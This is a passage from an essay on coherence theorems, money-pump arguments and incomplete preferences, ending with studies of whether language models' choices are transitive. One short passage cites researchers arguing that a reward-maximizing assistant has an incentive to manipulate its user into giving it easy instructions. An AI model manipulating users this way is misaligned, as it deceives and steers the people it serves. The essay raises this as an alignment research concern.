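Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Thornley had confused representation theorems with coherence theorems, and he offered to supply the missing pieces. He would money-pump anyone with cyclic preferences. If someone couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a cycle, and that person would have no reason to object. He said that adding the complete class theorem produced at least one coherence theorem.

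Thornley replied that the rule itself gives her a reason to object. He also pointed out that preferences without cycles can still fail to be transitive. A person could prefer A to B and B to C, but have a preferential gap between A and C. A commenter proposed letting such a person choose between A and C, then charging her a penny to move from C to B and another to move from B to A. But if she knows about the offers in advance, she can see that taking C leads to A minus two cents, so she takes A.

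Yudkowsky objected that one could also say the complete class theorem doesn't apply to a rock, because a rock has no preferences. He wanted to see a powerful agent whose actual choices were inconsistent but not dominated. Thornley described an agent like Iris and explained where the theorem's proof fails. Without completeness, we can't assign utilities to her options, so we can't derive the probabilities under which her policy is supposed to maximize expected utility.

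This answers the question about the proof better than the question about behavior. On any one afternoon, Iris may act like someone who prefers the album. Her preferential gap shows up only over several occasions. She sometimes picks the egg and sometimes the album, and still does when the dealer adds a dollar to one of them. Yudkowsky is right that the gap is less dramatic than it sounds, but he hasn't shown that it leaves her worse off.

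### Paying a dollar to keep the egg

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson agrees that Chang's pump fails, but he wouldn't let Iris use Thornley's rule. By the time the dealer offers her the egg for the album, she can no longer have both the egg and the dollar, and he thinks that lost options, like sunk costs, shouldn't affect her choice.

He thinks her mistake would be to accept the first trade. It could leave her with the egg alone, which is worse than what she has, and it couldn't lead to anything she prefers. A cautious person therefore refuses. He then constructs a pump that works on cautious people. With Iris's goods, it goes like this. She has the egg and two dollars, and can't compare the egg with the album however the dollars are divided. The dealer makes these offers in order until she accepts one:

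1. She pays $1 and keeps the egg.
2. She pays $2 and keeps the egg.
3. She swaps the egg and $1 for the album.
4. She swaps the egg and $2 for the album.

She might accept or refuse the fourth offer, so if she refuses the third, she may end up with the album and no money when she could have had the album and a dollar. Refusing can't get her anything she prefers to the album and a dollar, so she should accept the third offer.

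So at the second offer, she is choosing between the egg alone and the album with a dollar, and she might take either. If she refuses the first offer, she may end up with the egg alone and can't end up with anything she prefers to the egg and a dollar, so caution requires her to accept it. She pays a dollar to keep her egg, though she could have kept both dollars by refusing every offer.

Thornley's rule stops this pump too. Once Iris has refused to pay $1, she won't pay $2, and once she has refused the album with a dollar, she won't take it without the dollar. She ends up with either the egg and two dollars or the album and one dollar, and prefers neither to the other.

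So the dispute is again about whether past options can matter, as it was when Jones considered sticking to a plan. But Iris's rule is much easier to defend, because she never has to turn down anything she prefers, as Jones did when she had to turn down strawberry. Gustafsson anticipates a similar defense, in which Iris is certain to follow some rule for breaking ties. He replies that this would help only if breaking the rule were irrational, and that nothing in her remaining options could make it irrational.

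That reply may work if the question is what rationality requires of Iris, because she may then need a justification for the rule. But Thornley was asking whether advanced AI systems will end up with complete preferences, and for that it is enough that a system could follow the rule and avoid the losses.

The dispute also affects the other axioms. The pump against Jones's cycle doesn't require complete preferences, but Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all require them.

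Sami Petersen proves a formal version of the defense in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His chooser considers the plans still open to her and rules out any that are worse than another. Among the rest, she avoids those that are worse than a plan she could have chosen earlier. Petersen proves that nobody can force her into a sure loss, and that she will never drift into one or pass up a sure gain.

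Instead of transitivity, his proof needs only the weaker condition that she has no cycle of options in which each is at least as good as the next and one is strictly better. The result covers both people who predict their later choices and people who follow whichever plan currently looks best. For the second group, if there is uncertainty, he also has to assume that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the person plans to do after it.

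One worry is that her past refusals will eventually restrict her choices until she acts as if her preferences were complete. Petersen compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. He also considers a person who faces choices she didn't foresee. None of the gaps in her preferences close unless new options appear, and even then there is a permanent limit on how many can close.

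A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the gaps in the agent's preferences then all close at the first step, when she picks a plan. This is true of her behavior under that plan, but she could have picked another, and a small bonus wouldn't have decided which one she picked.

### A contract about pizza

*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, makes a different case against gaps in preferences. Wentworth and Lorell argue that people with such gaps pass up some sure gains. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* contrasts the standard of taking every sure gain with the less strict standard of avoiding sure losses.

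They imagine a mind with gaps as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. John and David are sharing a pizza, and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they can't compare anchovy with either topping. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

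Suppose that over 100 dinners, John and David will have mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy instead 20 times, and will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni instead 50 times. They sign a contract beforehand. John will never veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and before each dinner a random draw gives David a 40% chance of losing his veto over swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. They eat as much anchovy as before, but 20 fewer mushroom pizzas and 20 more pepperoni, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

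Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a mind with gaps of this kind has an incentive to complete its preferences, and that only a utility maximizer can avoid dominated strategies. They acknowledge some problems with the argument. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and they must agree on which offers are likely.

Thornley replied in the comments that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which he called a myopic veto rule. He agreed that people who follow this rule can end up with dominated strategies. But suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and know they can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. If they compare whole plans, as Petersen's chooser does, they will make both swaps, because they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They don't need a contract or a preference about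 anchovy.

The case is harder when they don't know which offers they will get. The contract gives John and David better odds, but on some evenings they get anchovy instead of mushroom, which John likes less. Whether they should prefer the contract depends on how to compare gambles over options they can't compare.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss this kind of problem in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. For example, suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes contains Iris's egg and which contains her album, and the dealer adds a dollar to the left box. The left box gives her the same chances as the right one, plus a dollar. But however the coin lands, she will be comparing an egg with an album, and adding a dollar to one of them won't give her a preference between them.

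Under stochastic dominance, she must prefer the left box because it gives her better prizes at the same odds. Under the rival principle of statewise maximality, she may take the right box because it is certain not to contain anything she likes less than what is in the left box. Francis and Gustafsson defend stochastic dominance.

If that is right, John and David should welcome the contract. But they could choose the policy with the better odds without signing anything, and still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni when offered the choice. So the contract is a good argument against vetoing each trade separately, but a weaker argument against having gaps in their preferences.

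### Gaps and independence

Giving up completeness also makes independence harder to defend. Lederman introduces a principle called negative dominance: if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The reasoning is that you will receive only one of the outcomes. Anyone with complete preferences can accept this principle easily, but Lederman proves that someone with certain kinds of gaps in their preferences can't satisfy both negative dominance and independence.

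Suppose a woman wants more apples and more oranges but can't compare gains in one with losses in the other. She is indifferent to a fair bet when only apples or only oranges are at stake. Here is Lederman's proof with a stake of four pieces of fruit. Each row has a one-in-four chance, and the numbers are changes in her apples and oranges.

| Fair bets on each fruit | After two improvements | After averaging |
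|---|---|---|
| +4 apples | +4 apples | +4 apples, −2 oranges |
| −4 apples | −4 apples, +4 oranges | −2 apples, +4 oranges |
| +4 oranges | +4 oranges | −2 apples, +4 oranges |
| −4 oranges | +4 apples, −4 oranges | +4 apples, −2 oranges |

The first column combines a fair bet on apples with a fair bet on oranges, so by independence it is exactly as good to her as not betting. The second column adds four oranges to one outcome and four apples to another, so it is better than not betting.

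In the first and last rows of the second column, she gains four apples and has equal chances of losing either four oranges or none. That is as good to her as gaining four apples and losing two oranges for certain. Averaging the other two rows in the same way gives the third column. By independence, she must prefer the third column to not betting. But she prefers neither of its outcomes to what she has now.

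She has to give up something. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* represents a person whose preferences have gaps with a set of expected utilities instead of a single one. On such views, she can keep independence and accept the bet, because its average result is an extra apple and an extra orange. Lederman keeps negative dominance instead, and shows that a theory without the full independence axiom is consistent. He also proves that the conflict remains even if she is cautious about risk, or if a large enough gain in one fruit would make up for a loss in the other.

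So a person with gaps may have a reason to violate independence that is unrelated to Ellen's liking for certainty or the mother's concern for fairness.

### Caring only where you end up

Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* doesn't involve a trader at all. A person moves between states for a fixed number of steps. At each step, her current state and her action determine the next state, and she cares only about the last one. Working backward from the end, the value of being in state s at time t is

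Vₜ(s) = the highest Vₜ₊₁(s′) among the states s′ she can reach next

A policy is best if it always takes her to a state with the highest value she can reach.

Suppose the taxi traveler can get from any city to any other in a day and cares only about where he is on Sunday. His policy is to go from San Francisco to Berkeley, from Berkeley to San Jose, and from San Jose to San Francisco. If he is in San Francisco on Saturday, this policy is best only if Berkeley is at least as good as the other two cities. The same must hold for San Jose if he is in Berkeley, and for San Francisco if he is in San Jose. So the policy is best from every starting point only if all three cities are equally good. If he prefers any one of them, then from some starting points he ends up somewhere worse than he could have.

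The theorem generalizes this by identifying which policies are best only for a person who doesn't care at all how things end. They are the policies whose choices contradict each other in a chain that connects every possible ending. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of someone who always stays where he is. His choices imply that each state is at least as good as all the others.

This answers the objection that real people rarely encounter money pumps, because the traveler wastes his opportunities even when nobody exploits him. Wentworth and Lorell add that the result holds approximately for people who choose approximately well. But uncertainty about which state one is in "completely destroys the proof".

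The theorem also starts with a value for every final outcome, and a commenter complained that this assumes most of what it is supposed to prove. Someone who stays put because he can't compare the cities has no such values. Wentworth and Lorell judge him only by his choices and count them as inconsistent, but he never ends up in a city he likes less than one he could have reached.

The theorem doesn't apply to people who care about the path for a different reason. Wentworth and Lorell set the value of everything before the end to zero. If we can reward earlier steps, every policy is best for some set of rewards, because we can reward whatever it does, as with the twitching robot. So the theorem doesn't show that the girl who pays to be chased is incoherent, since her fun comes along the way.

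Wentworth and Lorell accept this limit. They think coherence matters when someone is trying to influence things far away in time or space. Saving for retirement fits that description, but spending an afternoon in the garden does not.

### Looking for a general theorem

*Let's look for coherence theorems* tries to state the general claim precisely enough to test it. It conjectures that in any single-player game, with any number of turns, every strategy that doesn't maximize expected utility is dominated. The conjecture assumes only a transitive ranking of outcomes, which may be incomplete.

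The conjecture is false. Suppose a woman can either refuse to play a game or name any positive whole number. If she names a certain secret number, she dies. Otherwise, she wins a cookie. Refusing isn't dominated, because any number she names might be the fatal one.

But an expected utility maximizer would play, however much she values her life. Suppose her life is worth a billion cookies to her. There are infinitely many numbers, and at most two billion of them can each have a chance of one in two billion or more of being the secret one, so she can name one with a smaller chance. Her expected loss is then less than half a cookie, and she is almost certain to win a whole one. So someone who refuses to play is not maximizing expected utility, whatever her probabilities and utilities.

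A commenter thought this showed only that the definition of dominance was too strict, since it seems foolish to refuse every good bet because it might go wrong. The author replied that we can't call a bet good without probabilities, and the theorem was supposed to explain why a person needs them.

The counterexample uses infinitely many possibilities, so it isn't much use as advice. According to the author, the complete class theorem shows that the conjecture holds for one-turn games. The post leaves open whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum number of turns.

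### Who breaks which axiom

The table lists the people in these arguments, the axioms they break, and whether a theorem shows that they lose by their own standards.

| Person | Axiom broken | Does a theorem turn this into a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Mr. S. and the taxi traveler | Transitivity | Only for someone with fixed values for the endings, which a real cycle rules out. The pumps need further assumptions |
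| The girl who pays to be chased | None, if outcomes include the fun | No |
| Maurice | Transitivity, unless there are two ways of staying home | No |
| The self-torturer | Transitivity | No, though if he never stops he will wish he had never started |
| Iris | Completeness | No. Petersen's result shows how she can avoid one |
| Ellen and Frank | Independence | No. The pumps need assumptions about lost options |
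| The mother with one treat | Independence, unless outcomes include fairness | No |
| Alice and Bob, as a couple | Independence | No. They can avoid the loss by keeping to their plan |
| Someone who wouldn't accept any risk of death, however small, for $10 | Continuity | No. Gustafsson's argument falls just short of a money pump |
| Nora | None on any one day | No, but if she is naive, a trader can take $10 that she would want back on both days |
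| The rain bettor | None of the four, but she breaks the laws of probability | Yes, if she bets at the prices her credences imply |

Nora can lose money even though she satisfies all four axioms every day, and Iris doesn't have to lose anything despite breaking one. The axioms apply to a person's preferences at one time, but most of these losses come from a series of choices. To connect the axioms to these losses, we have to assume something about how a person's choices at different times should fit together, and Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about what to assume.

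## Whether an inconsistent agent has reason to become consistent

The coherence theorems don't establish that every rational agent is coherent, meaning that its preferences fit expected utility. The weaker claim that incoherent agents are under pressure to become more coherent could still be true.

### Where the pressure comes from

Katja Grace (2021) defends the weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. An agent might notice that it is wasting something it wants and correct itself. Its makers, or any process that selects for success, might favor a version that wastes less. Or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones.

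Grace is answering Shah's point that even a twitching robot maximizes some utility function. She agrees that an observer can find a utility function to fit any behavior, but this doesn't help a robot that wants something else. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple is enjoying the car. In the second car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

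In another of her examples, a software assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for limiting use to the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for evening access, although the $5 membership had no such restriction. We could invent preferences that fit all three choices. But if the assistant just wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

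Grace expects an agent that becomes consistent to end up with a more orderly version of what it already wanted. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting the exact series of trades it happened to make. It will also waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively.

She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still make the choices Allais described after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture. The pressure also seems to depend on how visible the loss is, since laboratory subjects gave up their preference reversals after about three costly trades, while gym members kept overpaying.

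### Jones considers reforming

An agent's makers and rivals can push it toward coherence whether or not it has any reason to cooperate. But the agent needs a reason to correct itself, and Grace says in a footnote that she isn't sure an incoherent agent has one.

Grace later developed this doubt into a puzzle. Suppose a man is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. He is willing to swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, so by his own valuations $1 is as good as $2. With more such swaps, he can value any loss as highly as any gain. He can say he would be better off coherent because he would keep more money, but he can also say he would be better off even less coherent, because he can assign any value to the money he would lose. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction.

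Jones is in a similar position. After three swaps with Mr. Whippee, she has her original vanilla and $3 less. She thinks this is worse than where she started, but she also considers each swap an improvement. It isn't obvious why she should change her preferences because of the first comparison and ignore the other three.

She could reply that three improvements needn't add up to an improvement, since concluding that they do requires assuming transitivity, which she rejects. So she doesn't have to say that everything is equally good, and she can still prefer to have the $3. But that is just one more preference, and she can't use it to decide which of the others to give up.

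Grace also observes that people who are slightly incoherent don't act as if everything were equally good, and that they seem to become more coherent over time. She wants to know why they move in that direction.

### Three ways to cut a circle

If we told the girl who pays to be chased to make her preferences transitive by reversing one of them, she would have three choices:

| Preference she reverses | New ranking, best first | What she does if she starts free |
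|---|---|---|
| Free over caught | Caught, chased, free | Pays two sweets to be caught, then stays caught |
| Caught over chased | Chased, free, caught | Pays one sweet to be chased, then runs forever |
| Chased over free | Free, caught, chased | Never starts a game |

The axioms allow all three rankings. Any of them would stop her sister, who gets no fun out of the changes, from spending all her sweets. Never starting a game saves the most sweets, but only because the sister starts out free. If she started out caught, she would spend none by staying caught. So if she chooses by counting sweets, she will favor whatever state she is already in.

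The girl shouldn't reverse any of her three preferences, because reversing any one would end the game and her preferences among whole afternoons are already consistent. Her sister does have an inconsistency to fix, but the axioms don't specify how.

One natural way to become consistent is to change as few preferences as possible. The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, draws an arrow for each preference and looks for the complete ranking that requires adding or removing the fewest arrows. For the sister, the three rankings in the table tie. Each takes two changes, removing one arrow and adding its opposite, while the other three possible rankings take four. Someone who prefers A to B and has no view about C also has three equally close rankings, because C can go anywhere in the ranking. In an example with seven options, five of them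 in a cycle, 49 of the 5,040 possible rankings tie for closest.

niplav's longer study, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, counts the ties for every possible pattern of arrows among up to five options, and for samples of the patterns with six or seven.

| Number of options | Average number of closest rankings | Patterns with a single closest ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 50% |
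| 3 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 4 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 5 | 9.4 | 10% |
| 6 | 18.1 | 6% |
| 7 | 36.4 | 4% |

The average nearly doubles with each new option, and niplav conjectures that it grows without limit. Most of these patterns are random and have many arrows missing, so a real person would probably have fewer ties to break.

Finding the closest rankings is also slow. Checking every ranking would mean going through about 3.6 million for ten options and more than two quintillion for twenty. Faster methods exist, but niplav proves that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of options grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

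A faster method, HodgeRank, scores each option so that the gaps between scores match the person's preferences as closely as possible. The sister's three states all get the same score, so she would no longer care which one she was in.

HodgeRank can also account for the strength of each preference. Suppose Jones would pay $1 to get strawberry instead of vanilla, $1 to get chocolate instead of strawberry, and $4 to get vanilla instead of chocolate. These amounts add up to $6 around the cycle, but in a consistent ranking they would add up to zero. HodgeRank subtracts $2 from each, which makes strawberry worth $1 less than vanilla, and chocolate $1 less than strawberry. Jones then ranks vanilla first, strawberry second and chocolate last. This keeps her strongest preference but reverses the other two, whereas the method of fewest changes would have reversed only one.

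Either method may also change preferences that were already consistent with each other. Someone might have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products, but not among foods in general. Ideally, a repair would leave her ranking of the fruits unchanged. In niplav's tests, HodgeRank preserved all such consistent parts in 87.5% of the patterns with five options, but in only 32.6% of a sample of patterns with ten.

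Changing preferences as little as possible and respecting their strength are sensible aims, but neither follows from the axioms. niplav (2023) reports using the axioms as a target for convenience, not as an endorsement.

### What coherence costs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why someone who doesn't believe in objective moral truths should make her values consistent. One of his examples is a cycle that many people find in their own moral views. World A contains only very happy people. World A+ contains the same people, even happier, plus many extra people whose lives are barely worth living. World Z has as many people as A+ and higher average happiness, but everyone's life is barely worth living. A+ seems better than A because it is better for everyone in A and the extra lives are worth living. Z seems better than A+ because it is happier on average and more equal, but A seems much better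 than Z.

She might just like being consistent. Carlsmith doesn't think this gives her enough reason to change her preferences, because consistency would be only one of the things she cares about, and it would be strange if it outweighed her horror at replacing A with Z. He distinguishes her cycle from a contradiction such as both buying a suit and not buying it, which nobody can choose to do. She can choose A+ over A, Z over A+, and A over Z when she faces them two at a time.

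Carlsmith finds money pumps less convincing than he once did. He argues that someone with this cycle can estimate what it will cost her and decide that she would gain more by practicing public speaking than by making her preferences consistent. He also objects to describing coherence as free money, because Jones goes against one of her preferences whichever swap she refuses, and she may care about that preference more than about a dollar.

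One reply is to treat each preference as a small agent with its own utility function, so that all of them could gain from a deal, as John and David did with their pizza contract. Carlsmith thinks this reads too much into the preferences. When Jones prefers strawberry to vanilla, she just has a view about which of the two to pick, and no part of her is trying to get as much strawberry as possible.

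He sees more force in arguments that don't involve trades. Suppose a woman prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. A coin toss will decide her prize:

| Ticket | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Apples | Pears |
| Second | Oranges | Grapes |
| Second, with its prizes switched | Grapes | Oranges |

The first ticket is better than the second however the coin lands. But if the second ticket's prizes are switched, which doesn't change their odds, the first ticket is worse however the coin lands. If she cares only about the odds of each prize, she has to prefer each ticket to the other. So cyclic preferences among fruits can produce contradictory preferences among gambles. She can avoid the contradiction by caring which prizes go together, as people do in regret theory, but then she has to give up another principle that most people find obvious.

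The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong treats consistency as a preference about preferences, and leaves it up to an inconsistent agent how much of it to want. Suppose a man wants a certain amount of company each week, so he seeks people out on some days and avoids them on others. We could call this an error and make him choose between company and solitude. We could accept it as a real preference for that amount of company. Or we could say that he really wants to feel connected, and that company is just a means. Armstrong warns against relying too heavily on any of these interpretations. If we call everything an error, the man has no preferences left. If we accept everything, his passing moods become permanent commitments. And if we look for something simpler behind every preference, we may end up replacing his friends with a drug that makes him feel connected.

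This approach works well for the girl, who would want to keep her changes of mind because the game depends on them. It also lets the sister choose among the three repairs, if she has a view about what kind of person she would like to be. But preferences about preferences can conflict too. Someone may want to be consistent about worlds A, A+ and Z, and also want to keep each of the three judgments that together make consistency impossible.

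### Other shapes a mind could take

Someone who decides to become more consistent might not want to become an expected utility maximizer. Salamon suggests that maximizing expected utility is one of several simple patterns that a mind can take as a model and get better at following. If so, people or AI systems that act like maximizers may partly be imitating a theory about what intelligent beings do.

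Salamon's tentative example of another pattern is an economy, which has no fixed utility function and violates independence. If there is a chance of drought, people who worry about it spend money preparing. They then have less money and influence if the rain comes, so the chance of drought changes what the economy produces even in wet years. Economies nonetheless become more powerful over time. Salamon doesn't know of any mathematics that explains how an economy protects itself from thieves and armies, but she doesn't know of any that explains how a maximizer stops parts of itself from developing their own goals, either.

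Byrnes raised the difficulty that when agents compete, one that cares only about the distant future will have more influence on it, other things equal, than one that also cares about something else. Salamon replied that such an agent might do best by creating agents unlike itself. If its only goal were to map one branch of mathematics, it might need researchers to explore other branches too. Supervising them all would take a lot of work, so it might prefer researchers who love mathematics in general. Byrnes agrees with her that many goals could be stable, because an agent that cares about something will usually reject a plan to stop caring about it, whether or not that thing is in the distant future.

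Another commenter expects a single elegant theory to replace expected utility theory, much as Darwin's theory brought order to biology. Salamon replies that evolution has produced eyes, sonar and a sense of smell, which serve some of the same purposes. Another suggestion in the discussion is to treat money pumps as one pressure among many, including limited computing power and the need to cooperate. On this view, a pure maximizer is what we'd get if we ignored all the other pressures. This seems a better way to put Salamon's point, and it fits Grace's argument, because pressure in one direction doesn't determine where an agent ends up.

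Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that rationality doesn't require coherence. They rely on Thornley's and Petersen's defense of incomplete preferences, but go further than Thornley, who took no position on what rationality requires. They also argue that for many utility functions, making choices that satisfy the axioms takes more computation than is practical. An agent with such a function has to either accept some inconsistency or satisfy the axioms by doing much worse at what it originally wanted.

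Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather build AI systems that are coherent only within a task. An assistant that gets a reward for following each instruction, and tries to maximize its total reward, has a reason to manipulate its user into giving it easy instructions. It would have no such reason if it ranked the ways of carrying out a given instruction but had a preferential gap between situations with different instructions. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

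None of this helps Jones much. The defense applies to preferential gaps but not to cycles, and the point about computing doesn't help her because ranking three flavors of ice cream takes little effort.

### Measurements in language models

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems become more coherent as they improve. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked language models to choose between two described outcomes at a time. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did, and a single utility function predicted choices better as models grew. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that, for seven newer models choosing among religions, animals, countries and policies, a single ranking predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to construct it.

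But these are only statements about what a model would choose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models pick tasks and then start work on the ones they picked. More capable models again had fewer cycles. Several models also strongly tended to favor an option because of its position. Because the experimenters shuffled the order, a model that always picked the first option would look like one that chose at random. More capable models may therefore have had fewer cycles partly because position influenced them less.

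Repeatable answers are not the same as transitive preferences:

| Chooser | Same answers every time? | Transitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Yes | No |
| Jim's adviser, who picks the closest meeting place | No | Yes, on any one day |
| A model that always picks the option first in the alphabet | Yes | Yes, though it ignores what the options are |

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models 12 sets of questions each, asking which of two moral violations was worse. In 36 of the 60 sets of answers, the model's more probable choices fit a single ranking. In only 8 did the model give each of those choices at least 90% probability. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, physical harm moved from worst to sixth worst in Grok's ranking of seven kinds of violation.

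When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models had neat rankings that largely agreed. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. The models had to answer immediately, and they might do better if they could reason first.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, criticize the assumption that a model has one ranking plus random noise. If such a model usually chose A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. A model that chooses A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time has no cycle in its usual choices, but its choice rates don't fit one noisy ranking. A model could therefore have very few cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues found,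 and still fail this stricter test.

Chawla and colleagues found such failures in seven fairly small models, even with the wording and order of the questions held fixed. Some were real cycles: asked whom a runaway car should kill, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The researchers suggest that a model switches between several consistent rankings, which would produce cycles just as the convinced democrat's three groups of voters do. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single one. But Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of their 60 sets of answers fit any mixture of transitive rankings, so this can't be the whole explanation. The failures also appeared when models compared the populations of cities, which suggests that some come from shaky knowledge rather than from values.

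Inconsistency matters more when a model makes choices for somebody else. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a person would pay for things. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $10. No single utility function could reproduce the models' estimates. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' economic choices depend on how the options are presented, and warns that a trader could money-pump a model whose choices form a cycle. The person who delegated the decision would lose the money, so she, like the owner of Grace's gym assistant, would have a reason to make the model consistent even if the model had none of its own.
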